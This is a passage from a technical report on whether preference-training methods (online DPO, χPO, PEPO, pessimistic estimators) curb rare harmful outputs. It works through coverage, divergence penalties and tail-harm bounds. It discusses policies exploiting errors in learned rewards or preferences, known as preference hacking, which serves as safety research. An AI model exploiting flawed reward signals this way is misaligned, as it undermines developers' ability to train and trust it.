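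The online policies still won more often at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap in best results was smaller on the harmlessness data than on summarisation and helpfulness. With both online and offline training, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model.

Wider coverage did not fully explain the advantage of online training. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. This policy was trained on the same responses and labels as the online one, but on three of the four datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons, it came close to the online result. A little shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to come from the exact current policy. But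 corrections do seem to need to arrive while the model is still making the error. A comparison that shows a rare harmful answer losing may therefore do less good if it comes thousands of steps before or after the model begins to favour that answer.

Results with HyPO show how much unlabelled samples can help. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Its reverse KL was 27 nats with HyPO and 45 with DPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, the win rates were 50.5% and 44.4%, and the KLs were 49 and 69. The smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the reduction in KL is the more reliable result. The KL penalty had a weight of only λ = 0.0001, which suggests that even a slight penalty matters in a direction that the DPO loss doesn't constrain.

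HyPO scored below published results for PPO on the same task. In general chat, it beat DPO 30.7 to 28.4 on AlpacaEval 2, but the researchers had also added a length penalty for that experiment. Training took 18 hours instead of 3.

Nearly all of these results measure average quality. Even on the harmlessness data, the raters and the golden model chose the better of two answers, and nobody counted how often either model gave dangerous advice. Tang and colleagues computed win rates over 2,048 prompts. With one answer per prompt, a dangerous answer that appeared once in 1,000 responses would affect about two comparisons and change the win rate by around a tenth of a percentage point. Song and colleagues warn that HyPO may not address toxic behaviour.

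### Whether the samples contain the harm

If the model gives a response with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a response has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is about np when np is small. A response with a probability of one in ten million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples. For a 95% chance of seeing it, you need about 3/p samples, or 30 million.

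The online runs of Tang and colleagues each lasted 4,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step and two responses per prompt, for a total of 256,000 responses. If the probability of a harmful answer stayed at one in 100,000 throughout a run, the answer would have had a 92% chance of appearing at least once. At one in ten million, the chance would have been 2.5%.

On-policy sampling has an advantage over a fixed dataset because p changes during training. If side effects of other updates make a harmful answer more common, it becomes more likely to appear and lose a comparison. Suppose each step uses one pair, side effects raise the log-probability of H by 0.001 per step, and every comparison that H loses lowers it by 0.1. H appears in a pair with probability of about 2p, so the two effects balance when 2p × 0.1 = 0.001, or p = 0.5%. Starting from one in a million, p would rise almost unopposed for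 more than 8,000 steps and then level off near 0.5%. Sampling would have prevented an outcome like policy B but still allowed a harmful answer to become 5,000 times as common.

The labeller must then recognise the harm. If it prefers the toxic cleaning mixture to a sound answer half the time, the comparisons have no net effect on how often the model recommends the mixture. If it prefers the mixture more often than that, because the answer is confident and clearly written, online training makes the mixture more common in later samples. Kim, Yun and colleagues assume in their theory that the labeller follows the true preferences exactly, and they note that otherwise the policy converges to the labeller's preferences.

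Developers can influence what the labeller looks for. When Guo and colleagues instructed their labeller to prefer shorter answers, the average response shrank from about 120 tokens to 40 and was still better than before training. Developers could similarly instruct a labeller to prefer safer answers. But judging safety can require expertise that comparing lengths doesn't, such as enough chemistry to spot a dangerous mixture.

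A reward model fitted offline also has a coverage gap, which matters more as training goes on because on-policy sampling gives it more and more responses unlike those it learned from. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model agreed less with the golden model over the course of online training, as the policy moved away from the original data. Guo and colleagues raise the same objection to online DPO that uses a reward model to label responses.

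More sampling cannot correct such a model. Kim, Yun and colleagues also study a family of methods that fit the policy directly to differences in reward scores, which avoids the noise of individual labels. These methods converge faster than online DPO, but only down to an error set by the reward model. That error is an average over responses from π*, so a badly wrong score for a response π* almost never gives would barely change it.

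### Choosing the pairs deliberately

If on-policy samples rarely contain the worst answers, a developer could deliberately add those answers to the training data. The offline lower bound does not rule this out, because it concerns pairs drawn from the starting policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues explain that for data from another source, that source's coverage replaces the starting policy's coverage. A well-chosen source can therefore make offline comparisons far more informative. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also defends further work on offline methods, particularly those that go beyond standard DPO, while accepting that online training often gives better results.

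Kim, Yun and colleagues show how to choose such a source with optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing the most informative observations. Their design is a distribution over prompts and responses that limits the largest uncertainty in any response's predicted reward. It depends only on the features, not on how likely each response is, so a developer can compute it before training. In the W, L, H example, if each response has its own feature, the design draws each one a third of the time, even though the reference model gives H only 1% of the time.

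Training then takes two rounds. In each, half of the pairs come from the current policy and half from the design. It needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. This number doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient or on the variation λ that made rare features require so many comparisons.

The error ε in this theorem is weighted by how much the features vary under π*, so a small ε alone guarantees little about features that only rare responses have. A step in the proof is more useful for rare responses, because it implies that the error in any response's predicted log-ratio, measured from a baseline for its prompt, is at most d times the typical error on the designed pairs. With d = 16 features and a typical error of 0.01, no prediction is off by more than 0.16, and every response's probability is within a factor of 1.4 of its target. In this idealised setting, choosing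 the pairs deliberately gives a bound for rare responses that sampling from the policy does not.

The method would be difficult to apply to a language model because it requires a list of features that determines the reward of every response, including whatever makes a response dangerous. It also requires a separate calculation over all possible responses to each prompt, and the researchers leave open whether this can be avoided. Their experiments tested online DPO and the reward-based methods, but not this sampler.

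A cruder way to do the same thing is to elicit harmful responses and add them as the rejected side of new pairs. A chemist could write the toxic cleaning advice in a minute, whereas a model that gives it once in a million times would need about a million attempts. Some of Anthropic's harmlessness data came from crowd workers who tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues similarly write in their survey of post-training that, for useful behaviour, outside data can show a model things it would not yet reliably produce, while on-policy data improve what it already does.

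The earlier experiments give some reason to expect this to work. Ren and Sutherland found that rewordings of a rejected answer lose probability along with it, and Razin and colleagues' filter, which raised refusal rates, tended to keep pairs that contrasted a refusal with a harmful reply. Tang and colleagues' results are some evidence against it. Offline training on pairs from a much stronger policy barely improved their models, and the most helpful offline data resembled what the starting model already wrote. Elicited harmful responses are, by design, unlike the model's usual output. But Tang and colleagues varied the quality of ordinary responses, so their experiment does not settle what happens when the rejected response is dangerous.

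Training can also steer the online samples towards responses of uncertain value. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) derives an online objective that favours reward estimates under which the policy scores well. The policy then tries responses that might be good, and the labeller judges them. This could expose a harmful answer that the current reward estimate overrates, which is the kind most likely to become more common during training. It would do little to find a harmful answer that the estimate already rates as poor.

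An elicited dataset covers the kinds of harm that someone thought to ask for, and a designed dataset covers the features that someone thought to include. For any other harm, the developer still depends on samples from the policy, which will seldom contain that harm until it has become fairly common.

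## Pessimism about unseen responses

A pessimistic method values each response at the low end of the range that the data allow, so training favours a poorly supported response only if it looks much better than the alternatives. The method needs no example of the harm, whereas sampling can reveal a harmful answer only after the model has begun to give it.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One answer to the bath question has an estimated reward of 0.80 ± 0.03, based on many comparisons, and another has an estimated reward of 0.90 ± 0.60, based on two. A method that ranks answers by their estimated rewards picks the second. A pessimistic method ranks them by their lower bounds, 0.77 and 0.30, and picks the first. An answer with no comparisons could have any reward between 0 and 1, so its pessimistic value is 0.

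Applied literally, this rule would limit a language model to repeating the dataset, because nearly everything a model writes is missing from its data. Practical methods need some other measure of how well the data support a response. Some of these methods guard only against wrong labels or rewards for responses in the data, which does little about responses outside it.

Huang and colleagues ask whether offline training goes wrong because the data lack information or because algorithms use the data badly. If the data don't cover the best response, no algorithm can reliably find it, so they aim only to do about as well as any policy the data cover. An algorithm can achieve this, but DPO often fails to.

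### Why KL is a weak penalty on rare harm

The RLHF objective already penalises leaving the reference model, through the reverse KL divergence. Suppose a policy raises the toxic mixture from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales every other response down to make room. The reverse KL is

0.001 · log(1,000) + 0.999 · log(0.999 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats.

The penalty is small because the logarithm turns a thousandfold increase into 6.9, and the average then multiplies 6.9 by one in a thousand. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. With Huang and colleagues' factor of one half, it is

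½ · (average of π/π_ref over responses from π, minus 1) ≈ ½ · (1 + 0.998 − 1) ≈ 0.5.

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.0006 units of reward and the chi-squared penalty is 0.05. If a reward model overrates the mixture by 1, giving it once in a thousand responses appears to add 0.001 to the average reward. That apparent gain exceeds the KL penalty but is far below the chi-squared penalty.

### The χPO loss

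Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang and colleagues propose, changes one line of DPO. Its derivation starts from an objective with both penalties:

average of r(x, y) over responses from π, minus β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref), minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). At the optimum,

r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a constant for the prompt.

DPO's version has only log z. The constant again cancels within a pair, which leaves the loss

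−log σ( clip[ βφ(z_w) − βφ(z_l) ] ), where φ(z) = z + log z.

Here z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. If true rewards range from 0 to R, the clip replaces values above 2R with 2R and values below −2R with −2R.

When the ratio is well below one, the logarithm dominates φ and χPO behaves much like DPO, but the added linear term z dominates when the ratio is large. At β = 0.1, raising the ratio from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 0.07 to a response's implicit reward under DPO and about 100 under χPO.

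The KL term remains because, with the chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses exactly zero probability, and the formula for the reward then fails for those responses. Any positive weight on the KL term prevents this.

### How far a response can rise

At the exact optimum, the reward formula limits the probability ratio z of every response. Probabilities add up to one under both models, so at least one response has a ratio of one or less, and its φ is at most 1. If all the rewards for a prompt lie within a range of width R, no other response's φ can be more than R/β higher. Every ratio therefore satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β, which means that no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β. With KL alone, the same argument gives log z ≤ R/β, so the limit is exp(R/β).

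| β, with R = 1 | Highest ratio under KL | Highest ratio under KL plus chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 201 |

(The earlier factor of 485 million for RLHF at β = 0.1 assumed scores between −1 and 1, a range of 2.) The last column slightly overstates what is possible. At β = 0.1, solving z + log z = 11 gives z ≈ 8.8.

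These limits hold for any reward function in the range, including one that is completely wrong about the toxic mixture. At β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a million can reach about 2% under the KL penalty, but no more than 11 in a million under the mixed penalty. The same factor applies to the total probability of all harmful responses, as with the earlier RLHF limit.

A developer could also get a limit of 11 from KL alone by raising β to 0.42, but ordinary answers would then improve less. Suppose a good answer has a reference probability of 10% and a reward of 1, and every other answer has a reward of 0. KL with β = 0.42 raises the good answer's probability to 55%. The mixed penalty with β = 0.1 raises it to 72%, because it penalizes moderate ratios lightly and large ones heavily.

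Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem in which a bad response is missing from the data. The reference model gives a decent answer half the time, each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and a worthless answer otherwise. The decent answer is worth ½. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The probability that neither rare answer appears in the data stays above a fixed positive level as n grows. When that happens, the learner may fit a reward function that swaps their values.

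With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, DPO's policy gives the rare bad answer 69% of the time, while χPO's policy, built from the same mistaken reward function, gives it 0.05% of the time. Raising β to 0.1 reduces DPO's figure to 1.5%, which looks tolerable on average but is still 290 times the reference probability.

The example also reproduces likelihood displacement. At β = 0.05, DPO lowers the probability of the decent answer from 50% to 31%, although that answer is the best in the data, while χPO raises it to over 99%. The displacement occurs here because the learner can choose between only two reward functions, and each assigns specific rewards to answers that don't appear in the data.

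### The guarantee behind χPO

The main theorem compares the average true reward J of the trained policy π̂ with that of any other policy π*. It assumes that:

- the reference model wrote the n pairs of responses;
- the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards from 0 to R;
- the class of policies Π that training can reach contains the optimum of the mixed objective;
- for every policy in Π, the implicit rewards βφ(π/π_ref) of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most V.

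With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, J(π*) − J(π̂) is then at most

V e^(2R) · √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + βC + V² e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ) / (βn).

C is the average-ratio coverage coefficient of π*, so the guarantee needs only single-policy coverage. The middle term is the error from being too cautious, and it grows with β. The last term is the error from trusting a wrong reward, and it shrinks as β grows. If the developer tunes β to C, both fall to the size of the square-root term. A developer who can't estimate C gets a weaker bound, with C² under the root.

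The proof bounds the implicit reward's error under a new policy. If the implicit reward has an average squared error of ε² on pairs from π_ref, then its average error on responses from a policy π is at most about ε√(1 + D), where D is the chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref. The penalty βD grows faster than this square root, so after the penalty is subtracted, reward errors can favor a policy by at most about ε + ε²/β, however far it moves from π_ref.

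KL has no such relation to the error. In the earlier example, a tiny average squared error was enough to raise the probability of a toxic answer from one in a million to about 50%. That policy's gain of 0.69 in imagined reward exceeds its KL penalty, which is 0.62 at β = 0.1. A chi-squared penalty would be 12,500, far more than the gain.

The number of comparisons required grows with e^(4R), which is 55 for R = 1 but 485 million for R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential growth in R to the Bradley-Terry model, because a label provides almost no information about the size of a large gap in reward.

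### What the χPO loss leaves free

The limit of 1 + R/β applies to the exact optimum of an objective that includes every response. But a developer minimises the χPO loss on a finite dataset, and that loss still uses only the two responses in each pair.

Suppose labellers compare W with L many times and choose W in a share p of cases. Provided the clip is not active, the loss is lowest when

φ(z_w) − φ(z_l) = log[ p / (1 − p) ] / β.

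Let c = φ(z_l). Every minimiser then has the form z_l = φ⁻¹(c) and z_w = φ⁻¹( c + log[p/(1 − p)]/β ). Because φ takes every real value, c can be as low as we like. As c falls, the probabilities of W and L both approach zero, and the remaining probability can go to any unseen response.

In the W, L, H example, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and β = 0.1, the following two policies have the same χPO loss.

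| Policy | W | L | H | Difference in implicit reward, W minus L | χPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.314 | 0.548 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.897 | 0.314 | 0.548 |

Policy B from the earlier example no longer ties with A, since dividing both probabilities by nine changes the difference in φ. But lowering L a little further restores the tie, and H still ends up near 90%. If a dataset has a single label for the pair, the clip makes the loss stop decreasing once the difference reaches 2R. The constant c is still free in that case.

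The assumption about V excludes policy D. Under D, the implicit reward of H exceeds that of L by 9.9. If V were 2, no response could exceed 1 + V/β = 21 times its reference probability, so the probability of H could not exceed 21%. The same assumption would also limit DPO, but the limit would be exp(V/β), or 485 million, times the reference probability, which is too high to be useful.

The clip doesn't enforce the assumption, because it acts only on pairs in the dataset, and D's difference of 0.314 is well inside the clip's limits. In principle, a developer could discard every policy that breaks the limit for any pair of responses, but Huang and colleagues accept that this may be difficult in practice.

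They also analyse a version of RLHF that fits a bounded reward model and subtracts β · π/π_ref from the score of each sampled response. Because the reward model is bounded, the guarantee no longer involves V. If the policy has made the toxic mixture a thousand times as likely as before, each sample of it carries a penalty of 100, compared with 0.69 under KL. But this version needs samples from the policy, and a mixture that the policy produces once in a thousand responses will seldom be among them.

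### Tests of χPO

Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with one billion parameters to summarise forum posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
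| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, one pass with β = 0.05, the difference was within the noise. χPO did better when training was long or regularisation was weak, and its policy also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL. The summaries in the dataset are older than the Pythia model, so the theorem's assumption about where the data came from did not hold. The results fit the theory's account of average quality, but the test did not track any rare kind of output.

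### Pessimism about the reward function

In 2024, Zhihan Liu and others proposed another approach, which picks the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method chooses this reward function to make the policy score poorly relative to the reference model, with a penalty for fitting the labels poorly.

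This is hard to compute for a language model. It simplifies if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Then it doesn't matter whether the policy or the adversary's reward function is chosen first, and the problem reduces to DPO+SFT, which adds a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the DPO objective. The SFT term rewards a high average of log π(y|x) over responses from π_ref.

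Maximising this term is the same as minimising the forward KL, so it distinguishes policy A, at 0.33 nats, from policy B, at 2.46. But it penalises rare harm even less than the reverse KL does. Raising the toxic share of the mixture from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 0.001 nats, a sixth of what it adds to the reverse KL.

The problem with two rare answers shows what can go wrong when the set of candidate reward functions isn't convex. The two candidates are mirror images and fit the data equally well. By symmetry, the supervised term also has the same value for the two policies they lead to, so training can return the policy that favours the bad answer, whatever weight that term has. If the set included the average of the two functions, the adversary would choose it. Both rare answers would then be worth ½, and neither would gain on the decent one.

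Huang and colleagues prove this for every β. For β up to 1/(2 log n), DPO+SFT can fall short of a well-covered policy by a fixed amount, however large n is. For larger β, the shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n. The reward functions that a neural network can represent don't form a convex set, so the original guarantee does not extend to language models. The proof concerns the worst case, though. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, a similar term on the preferred responses prevented refusal rates from falling.

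Fisch and colleagues, who described the degenerate minimisers of DPO, proposed reward distillation as a remedy. The developer fits an explicit reward model r̂ to the comparisons, then trains the policy to reproduce its reward differences by minimising

( r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] + β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] )².

As with IPO, the target is finite even when a pair has a single label. A pessimistic version uses a family of reward models, on the assumption that at least one is a reasonable guide to the true preferences. Fisch and colleagues reported that this made training more robust when the preference data were skewed.

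The distillation loss depends only on ratios within pairs, so the scaling argument applies to any response outside those pairs. But the loss needs no labels, so a developer can add pairs that nobody has compared, including ones with harmful answers. The policy then learns about those answers from the reward models. If all of these models were fitted to comparisons that never involved toxic gas, they may all give the mixture too high a score.

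### Ensembles that must agree

PEPO, or pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation, measures support by agreement among several models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Split the preference data into L separate parts.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly more cautious form of the DPO loss, using a small set of added weights for each policy.
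3. Give each response a final probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, apart from correction terms.
4. To generate text, draw a response from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by that policy's own value. If it fails, draw again.

Suppose an ensemble includes policies A and B, which give H probabilities of 0.01 and 0.89. Ignoring the correction terms, the lowest values for W, L and H are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.01. They sum to 0.12, so after rescaling, the final policy gives H a probability of 8.3%. That is below B's 89%, but it is above A's 1% because the two policies also give W different probabilities. The sampler needs about eight draws on average per accepted response.

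Agreement filters out errors that differ between ensemble members. If one part of the data happens to raise the value for the toxic mixture and another doesn't, the ensemble uses the lower value. Agreement doesn't remove errors that all members share. Every member of a PEPO ensemble starts from the same model, so all of them could make the shift from "No" to "Yes" that Razin and colleagues observed.

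The theory contains a separate correction that does concern unseen responses. It lowers a response's value by an amount roughly proportional to e^R/(e^R + N), where N is the number of times the response occurs in the data. With R = 1, this fraction is 1 for an unseen response and 0.21 for one that occurs ten times. The correction multiplies the fraction by 6e^(3R), or about 120, so at β = 0.1 an unseen response would almost never survive.

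Barla and colleagues replace this correction with a constant in their experiments. A constant lowers every response's score equally and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so only the disagreement between members can suppress an unseen response. Keeping the full correction would confine a language model to strings from its dataset.

Their theorem's guarantee depends only on single-policy coverage and doesn't require knowing μ. It assumes a finite table of prompts and responses, and the number of comparisons it needs grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is astronomical for paragraphs of text. The theorem supports the idea of worst-case agreement but gives no usable figure for a language model.

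PEPO has an advantage over χPO because it doesn't need to know μ. χPO treats a low probability under π_ref as a sign that the data contains few examples of a response, which is correct only if the data was sampled from π_ref. In a small simulation with three possible responses, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO when π_ref matched μ. When π_ref rarely gave the best response but the data contained it often, χPO wrongly treated that response as uncertain and failed, while PEPO still worked.

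The opposite mismatch is worse for safety. Suppose the reference model gives the toxic mixture 1% of the time, but the preference data come from a model that never does. χPO then does not treat the mixture as poorly supported, and its penalty begins only when the mixture's probability moves away from 1%.

Barla and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a mix of models including GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose in the early passes and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's stayed higher throughout. PEPO also beat χPO and DPO+SFT. Barla and colleagues expect PEPO's lead over those two methods to be smaller on responses generated by the reference model, where the two methods' guarantees apply.

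The exact method, which draws whole responses and rejects some of them, is slow, so the large experiments took the lowest probability at each token instead. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, the exact method won 72.7% of the time after one pass, and the token-level version won 67.8%. These tests measured only instruction-following.

### Pessimism when preferences form cycles

The methods so far assume that a single reward explains the labels. But real preferences can be cyclic, with answer A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Some methods therefore use a preference model, as Horwitz and colleagues do, and look for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy.

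Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, warn that the obvious pessimistic estimators perform poorly in this setting when the data have systematic gaps. For example, suppose W beats L 90% of the time and no data compare H with either. A simple pessimistic method picks the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate against any opponent, under any preferences that fit the data. Always giving W guarantees a win rate of 0%, because H might beat it every time. Giving W and H half the time each guarantees 25%, because H at least ties with itself, and no other policy guarantees more. The method therefore gives H, an unseen response, half the time.

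Huang and colleagues prove that, with general preferences, no algorithm can always find a near-optimal policy from data that cover only an optimal one, even if the optimal policy never makes a response more than twice as likely as π_ref does. The data must also cover policies that do well against whatever policy the algorithm returns.

Gupta and colleagues address this by restricting the opponents to responses in the support of the data. In the example, always giving W then guarantees a win rate of 50%, and any use of H lowers the guarantee. Their algorithm, P3O, trains a policy against a preference model, which it repeatedly adjusts to rate the policy's current responses lower, within what the data allow. A simpler variant, PRPO, does the same with a reward model.

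This form of pessimism applies to unseen responses, but only those the policy currently produces. On summarisation and a helpful-assistant task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, both algorithms scored higher than DPO and a standard reinforcement learning method, and further training did not make them worse. The standard methods needed strong KL penalties to avoid exploiting errors in the learned preferences, and those penalties also limited their improvement.

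### Uncertainty about the labels

*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to the comparison itself. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives each prediction a set of outcomes that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The developer fits a pilot policy to some of the labelled pairs and uses the rest to measure how often the policy's predictions are wrong. For each new, unlabelled pair, the method then produces a set of plausible outcomes, which contains a win for the first response, a win for the second, or both.

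Each set of outcomes implies a range of reward gaps, and the final policy trains against the worst gap in the range. Let m be the difference between the two implicit rewards. If the set says only that the first response wins, the objective to maximise is

log σ(m) − ε · max(m, 0),

where ε is the largest chance of the opposite outcome that the range allows. For ε = 0.1, the best m corresponds to a 90% preference. Ordinary DPO with a single label would push the preference towards 100%. If either response could win, the best m is zero and the policy treats the pair as a tie.

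This is a sensible defence against noisy labels. But the objective depends only on m, which is the same for policies A and B, so the scaling argument applies unchanged. The uncertainty sets cover only the candidates presented to the method.

The guarantee deals with unseen responses by assuming that the data cover every policy training could return. DPO needs the same coverage. The guarantee bounds the shortfall by an error on the candidate pairs times a coefficient that compares errors on responses from the best policy and any candidate policy with errors on the data. This coefficient is infinite if a candidate policy fits every pair in the data distribution but misjudges a response that never appears there. A lower bound for the same method also shows that its pessimism can leave a bias that no amount of unlabelled data removes.

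The main experiment used the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, with six candidates per prompt. On responses already in the dataset, LatentCP-DPO ranked 66.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO, and its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller at the same target coverage.

### The cost of staying near the reference model

A limit on probability ratios applies to good and bad responses alike. Suppose an excellent answer has a reference probability of one in a thousand, and a correct reward function gives it 1 and every other response 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives this answer 96% of the time, while the optimal policy under the mixed penalty gives it only 0.9% of the time. The χPO guarantee doesn't help here, because a policy that always gives this answer has C = 1,000, so the term βC is 100.

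The same limit can preserve harmful behavior even when the reward is correct. Suppose the reference model refuses a dangerous request 5% of the time, and the reward function correctly assigns 1 to refusal and 0 to compliance. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty raises the refusal rate to 99.9%, but the mixed penalty raises it to only 40%, so the model still complies 60% of the time.

Lowering β to 0.005 solves this problem because refusals need only a twentyfold increase and the limit rises to 201-fold. But a toxic answer that began at one in a million could then reach 201 in a million if the reward function scores it too highly. The protection works best when the reference model already refuses reliably and a small multiple of its harm rate is still acceptable.

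## What average guarantees and test samples say about the tail

Most guarantees for preference training bound average reward. For example, the χPO theorem of Huang and colleagues bounds J(π*) − J(π̂), the gap in average true reward between a comparison policy and the trained one, by some small ε. We can learn about harm from such a bound only if we also know how badly harmful responses score.

### From average reward to a harm rate

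Suppose every harmful response scores at least Δ below the best response to the same prompt, and let π* always give the best response. Each harmful response then costs π̂ at least Δ compared with π*, and no other response can win any of it back. If π̂ gives harmful responses with probability p, its average falls short by at least pΔ, so

p ≤ ε/Δ.

CVaR, the average shortfall over the worst α share of responses, has a similar bound. No response has a negative shortfall, so these responses contribute at most the whole average shortfall, ε, and their own average is at most ε/α.

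With rewards from 0 to 1 and Δ = 1, an ε of 0.01 means that at most 1% of responses are harmful and that the average shortfall in the worst 10% is at most 0.1. For the worst 0.1%, the limit is 10, which rules nothing out because no shortfall can exceed 1. On this scale, the CVaR bound is informative only if α is larger than ε.

The error in these theorems typically falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If every other factor in the bound were 1, the 170,000 or so dialogues in Anthropic's HH dataset would give an error of 0.0024, limiting harm to about 1 response in 400. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 100 million comparisons. Coverage and the size of the policy class multiply the number needed. In the χPO theorem, with R = 1, V = 1 and a coverage coefficient of 10, that limit would take 55 billion comparisons, before accounting for the number of candidate policies.

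Extending the reward scale so that harmful responses score lower loosens the limit on p, because Δ can't exceed the range of rewards R, while the χPO bound on ε grows exponentially in R.

Single-policy guarantees hold for any comparison policy π* that the data cover, but ε gives a bound on harm only if π* is the best policy. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and the comparison policy averages 0.95 because some of its answers are clumsy. A trained policy could match that average by giving perfect answers 95% of the time and toxic ones, which score 0, the other 5%. One workable comparison policy is the reference model restricted to its top-scoring answers. If those make up a tenth of the reference model's output, the coverage coefficient is 10.

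Huang and colleagues point out that single-policy coverage also keeps π̂ from being much worse than π_ref itself. This guarantee applies to average reward, so harmful responses can still become much more common. Suppose the reference model averages 0.70 and gives the toxic mixture once in a million responses. A trained policy scores 0.76 on ordinary answers but gives the mixture once in a hundred responses, for an overall average of 0.75. The trained policy has the higher average even though it gives the toxic mixture 10,000 times as often.

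J also averages over prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 always gets a toxic answer and every other prompt gets a perfect one, the average shortfall is only 0.0001.

### The harm that remains at the optimum

Some theorems bound the distance between π̂ and a target policy instead of the reward lost. Kim, Yun and colleagues prefer this measure because they consider it stricter, and because maximising reward can hide undesirable behaviour. Their distance includes the KL divergence from π* to π̂, which is the average of log(π*/π̂) over responses drawn from π*.

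A bound on this divergence limits harm more efficiently than a bound on average reward does. If π* almost never gives a harmful response and π̂ gives one with probability q, then π̂ has only 1 − q of its probability left for the responses π* gives. The divergence is then at least about q, so a divergence of 0.0001 keeps the probability of harm near or below 1 in 10,000. The divergence can also fall as 1/n, so the amount of data needed includes a factor of 10⁴ instead of 10⁸. In the worst case, that amount is still multiplied by the coverage factor C, because Kim, Yun and colleagues' lower bound on this divergence for offline methods is about C/n.

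Horwitz and colleagues also prove a 1/n rate for their risk-averse preference games. Their proof requires every pair of responses to appear in the data, and under uniform sampling the constant grows with the cube of the number of possible responses. For a prompt with 1,000 possible responses, this is a factor of a billion.

Even a policy that matches its target exactly keeps some harm, because the target does. For rewards between 0 and R, the RLHF optimum satisfies

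π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x) ≥ exp(−R/β),

since the numerator is at least 1 and Z(x), an average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, is at most exp(R/β). However bad a response is, the optimum never multiplies its probability by less than exp(−R/β).

| β, with R = 1 | Lowest possible ratio to the reference model | Lowest harm rate reachable from 1% |
|---|---|---|
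| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 in 10 million |
| 0.05 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 in 100 billion |

At β = 0.1 this floor is very low, but a response gets near it only if it scores 0 and nearly everything else scores 1. If ordinary answers score 0.8 and a dangerous one scores 0.5, the odds of the dangerous answer fall by a factor of exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. A harm rate of 1% then falls to 0.05%. This limit applies even with full data coverage and perfectly known rewards, because the KL penalty penalizes the policy for lowering the probability of responses that the reference model gives.

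Adding the chi-squared penalty raises the floor slightly, to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at β = 0.1. DPO with a single label per pair can push rejected responses below the floor, but directly only for responses in the data.

Horwitz and colleagues prove the same kind of lower bound for their games. They use it to keep the logarithms in their loss bounded, as their generalisation guarantee requires. The bound also means that the probability of a harmful response at the equilibrium can't be zero.

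### The price of a deeper tail

A developer could include CVaR in the objective instead of inferring the tail from an average. Horwitz and colleagues show that with offline comparisons, this reduces the effective sample size from n to αn, where α is still the tail's share. Their theorem writes it as n(1−α) because their α marks where the tail begins. With 10,000 comparisons, the worst 0.1% contains ten.

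The theorem's bound on the KL divergence from the risk-averse equilibrium includes a factor of one over the tail share squared. That factor is 100 for the worst 10% and a million for the worst 0.1%. It may be pessimistic, because the effective sample size alone would suggest a factor of one over the tail share, without the square. The theorem also defines the tail as the opponent responses against which a given response does worst, and a response can do badly against some opponents without being dangerous.

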